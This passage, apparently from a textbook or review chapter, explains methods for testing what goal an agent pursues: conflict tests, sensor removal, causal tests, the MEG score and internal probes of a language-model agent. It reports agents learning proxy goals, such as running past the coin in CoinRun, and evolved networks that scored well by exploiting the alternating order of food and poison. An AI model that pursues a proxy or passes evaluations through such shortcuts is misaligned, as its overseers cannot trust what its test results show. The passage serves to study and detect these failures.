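This number assumes that the trials are independent. If the forager's program is deterministic and the layout never changes, it will make the same choice every time, so ten trials provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are 9 to 1. The number also depends on the 90% figure. If that were 60%, nine red choices in ten would favour "seek red" by only about 26 to 1. The forager must also behave in the test as it would elsewhere, and Ofria's organisms in Avida did not.

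The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. A forager that avoids blue, or goes to the brighter berry, might choose red just as often as one that seeks red. The figure of 43 million would then still be correct for the two hypotheses compared, but it would be misleading as evidence that the forager seeks red. To rule out these alternatives, the experimenter needs further conflicts, such as a choice between a red stone and a nourishing green berry.

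### Conflict tests on trained agents

The best-known test of this kind used trained agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still run and jump competently, so its low score came from pursuing a different objective. The experiment showed that an agent can learn a proxy for the intended objective, but not which proxy it will learn when several are available.

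Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question with 108 agents. They trained each agent in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents a second time, usually with a different object. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 trials per pair. Pairing a red diamond with a blue cross, for example, tested whether an agent trained on red crosses would follow colour or shape.

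They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score s, with the probability of choosing A over B set to

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

A gap of 2.2 between two scores means the agent chooses the higher-scoring object about nine times in ten. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Each agent's choices therefore roughly followed a single ranking, although nothing in training required this.

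The agents usually favoured shape over colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. If the goals of the two stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less, so reversing the order of the stages could change what it preferred. Something similar might happen in evolution when a designer changes the fitness function in stages. But these agents used a type of image-processing network already known to favour shape, so their preferences may not carry over to evolved controllers.

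### The networks that ignored the food

A rival hypothesis can be one that nobody has thought of. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved neural networks that had to learn which items were food and which were poison. A network saw one item at a time and either ate it or ignored it. It received one signal after eating food and another after eating poison. Ellefsen and colleagues reassigned the items at random in each lifetime, so that a network couldn't inherit the answers.

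Lehman and colleagues describe evolved networks that scored well and seemed to be learning. When researchers inspected the networks, they found almost no connections or internal neurons. The networks ignored most of their sensory input, so they could not have been recognising food or poison. The two had always alternated, and the networks were simply reversing their last response.

One rule that would do this is "eat unless the last item brought a reward". If the first item is food, the network eats it, skips the poison, and then eats again because the skipped item brought no reward. If the first item is poison, it makes one mistake and is right from then on. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the items in random order, so that each was equally likely to be food or poison whatever came before, and the rule would be right only half the time.

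More testing of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. In the published experiment, Ellefsen and colleagues scored the final networks over 80 random lifetimes, with the items in a random order each day. If the items had alternated in all 80 lifetimes, a network that ignored them would still have scored almost perfectly. Reassigning the items ruled out inherited knowledge of them, but it had no effect on a rule that ignored which item was which.

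### Removing sensors or parts of the program

Those networks were easy to inspect because they had so few connections. With a larger controller, an experimenter can disable a sensor, a connection or a block of code and see what changes, as with the light-switching robot's camera. Such tests can correct an observer's idea of what an agent is doing. Floreano and Urzelai mention a robot that had evolved to tell shapes apart by comparing just two of its camera's light receptors. Covering the other receptors should make little difference to its behaviour, even though an observer might say it recognises triangles.

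Removing a part of an agent shows what a behaviour depends on, but may not show what the behaviour is for. Without colour vision, the forager would wander whether it sought red itself or only used red to find energy. Disabling the energy sensor before the conflict test is more informative, because a forager that seeks red should choose as before, while one that seeks energy can no longer learn that the blue berries provide energy.

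Removing sensors can also mislead. If either of two sensors is enough for a task, removing them one at a time changes nothing, even though the agent needs one of them. A disabled sensor may also give the network input patterns that its ancestors never encountered, and the network may fail for that reason alone. A less disruptive method is to replace the sensor's readings with readings recorded on another trial, which stay in the normal range but no longer carry information about the agent's current surroundings.

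### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It tries to go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves in its chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

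$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.7$$

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse should switch to left. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide right when it tries to go left. The mouse has to know about the change, for example through repeated trials.

The mouse might want the cheese, or it might just want to be on the right-hand square when cheese is likely to be there. To find out which, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same on both sides. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

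The same step could test whether the forager seeks red for its own sake or for energy. The experimenter would hold the forager's energy fixed whatever it ate, let it learn this, and then change which moves lead to red berries. If the forager worked out the new route, it would be treating red as a goal in itself.

But the answer depends on what the experimenter measures. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the real goal is missing from the list of variables, their procedure labels its causes as goals. Someone who recorded berries but not energy could conclude that a forager seeking energy was seeking berries. Their proof also assumes that agents find the best response to every change. A real agent may have a goal and still adapt too slowly or too badly to pass the test.

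### Which system is adapting?

The simplest forager, which has a fixed rule to approach red, fails the causal test because it would keep approaching red even if only blue berries were nourishing. The forager itself wouldn't adapt, but if evolution continued for several hundred more generations, the population would probably come to approach blue.

Kenton and colleagues discuss similar cases. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

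That seems right for the simple forager, but the experimenter started with a different question. A test of the whole evolutionary process should identify energy at the end of life, because selection used it. It wouldn't predict what today's forager will do on a new grid. To predict that, the experimenter should test the individual and count only adaptation within its lifetime. A forager that learned from its energy sensor could then pass without any help from evolution.

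An individual can also fail the test despite having an internal objective. An example is the forager that compares moves by how much red each would bring into view. If the experimenter swaps its controls so that "left" moves it right, and its estimates can't change, it will keep making the wrong move even though its objective is the same. Evolution can fail the test too. The Avida populations rewarded only for the logic function EQU never evolved it, so the test would have shown no adaptation to the reward over the length of that experiment.

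Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states can be read consistently as beliefs about a decision problem in which some facts are hidden, regardless of how the machine was created. Under this test, a fixed controller can count as an agent. However, even a machine with no outputs can be read consistently as influencing the hidden facts, so a reading that includes actions doesn't show that the machine affects anything.

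### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\operatorname{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi'(D\mid\text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

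Here U is a utility function for the proposed goal, and π is how the agent actually chooses. Each D is a decision, Pa_D is what the agent observes before making it, and |D| is the number of options. The set Π_U contains models of agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill. For each average utility an agent could achieve, the set includes the most random way of choosing that achieves it. The formula uses whichever model best predicts the agent's decisions.

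Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes to that side 80% of the time. The best model also chooses the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

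On its original grid, the forager has the same MEG for red as for energy if the same moves are always best for both. In the conflict test, it chooses red nine times in ten, which gives a MEG of 0.37 for both red and energy. The scores are equal because the formula scores a policy as highly for systematically avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative when the agent does worse than random. Red then scores 0.37 and energy −0.37.

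The correction leaves a second difficulty, which is telling means from ends. If an agent's decisions affect one quantity only through another, MacDermott and colleagues prove that its MEG for the intermediate quantity is at least as high as for the final one. For example, if moving used no energy and the forager's moves affected its energy only through the berries it ate, it would always look at least as goal-directed towards berries as towards energy. The causal test can separate the two goals by breaking the link between berries and energy.

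MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a small simulated world with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for goal regions one to four squares long. As the goal region grew from one square to four, MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When the algorithm could search for any utility function that predicted the behaviour well, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the one they were optimised for. An experimenter who took the best-fitting goal as the real one would have been wrong about what the policies were optimised for.

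MEG also depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so the experimenter has to exclude such goals. MEG covers behaviour only in the situations tested, so a high score on the original grid is weak evidence of what the agent will do when red and energy conflict.

### Looking inside a language-model agent

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to both behavioural and internal tests. It argues that behavioural measures need precise definitions of goals and agents, which fail in complex settings, while internal tests assume that goals are stored somewhere researchers can find them. Goal-directed behaviour might instead come from an agent's interaction with its surroundings. The simplest forager, for example, reliably finds food without storing any goal of doing so. This objection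 is weaker against internal tests of agents that do compare options.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a marked square. In one test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have led the model to treat the key as necessary, so these results are not clear evidence of a goal of collecting keys.

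Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small models that decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This evidence could help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. If an agent heads for an empty square and its internal map places the goal there, the error is probably in the map. Similarly, a forager might approach red because it represents red as food or because it seeks red itself. A probe can show that the information is present, but to find out whether the agent uses it, an experimenter would have to alter the internal activity that encodes it and see whether the agent's choices change.
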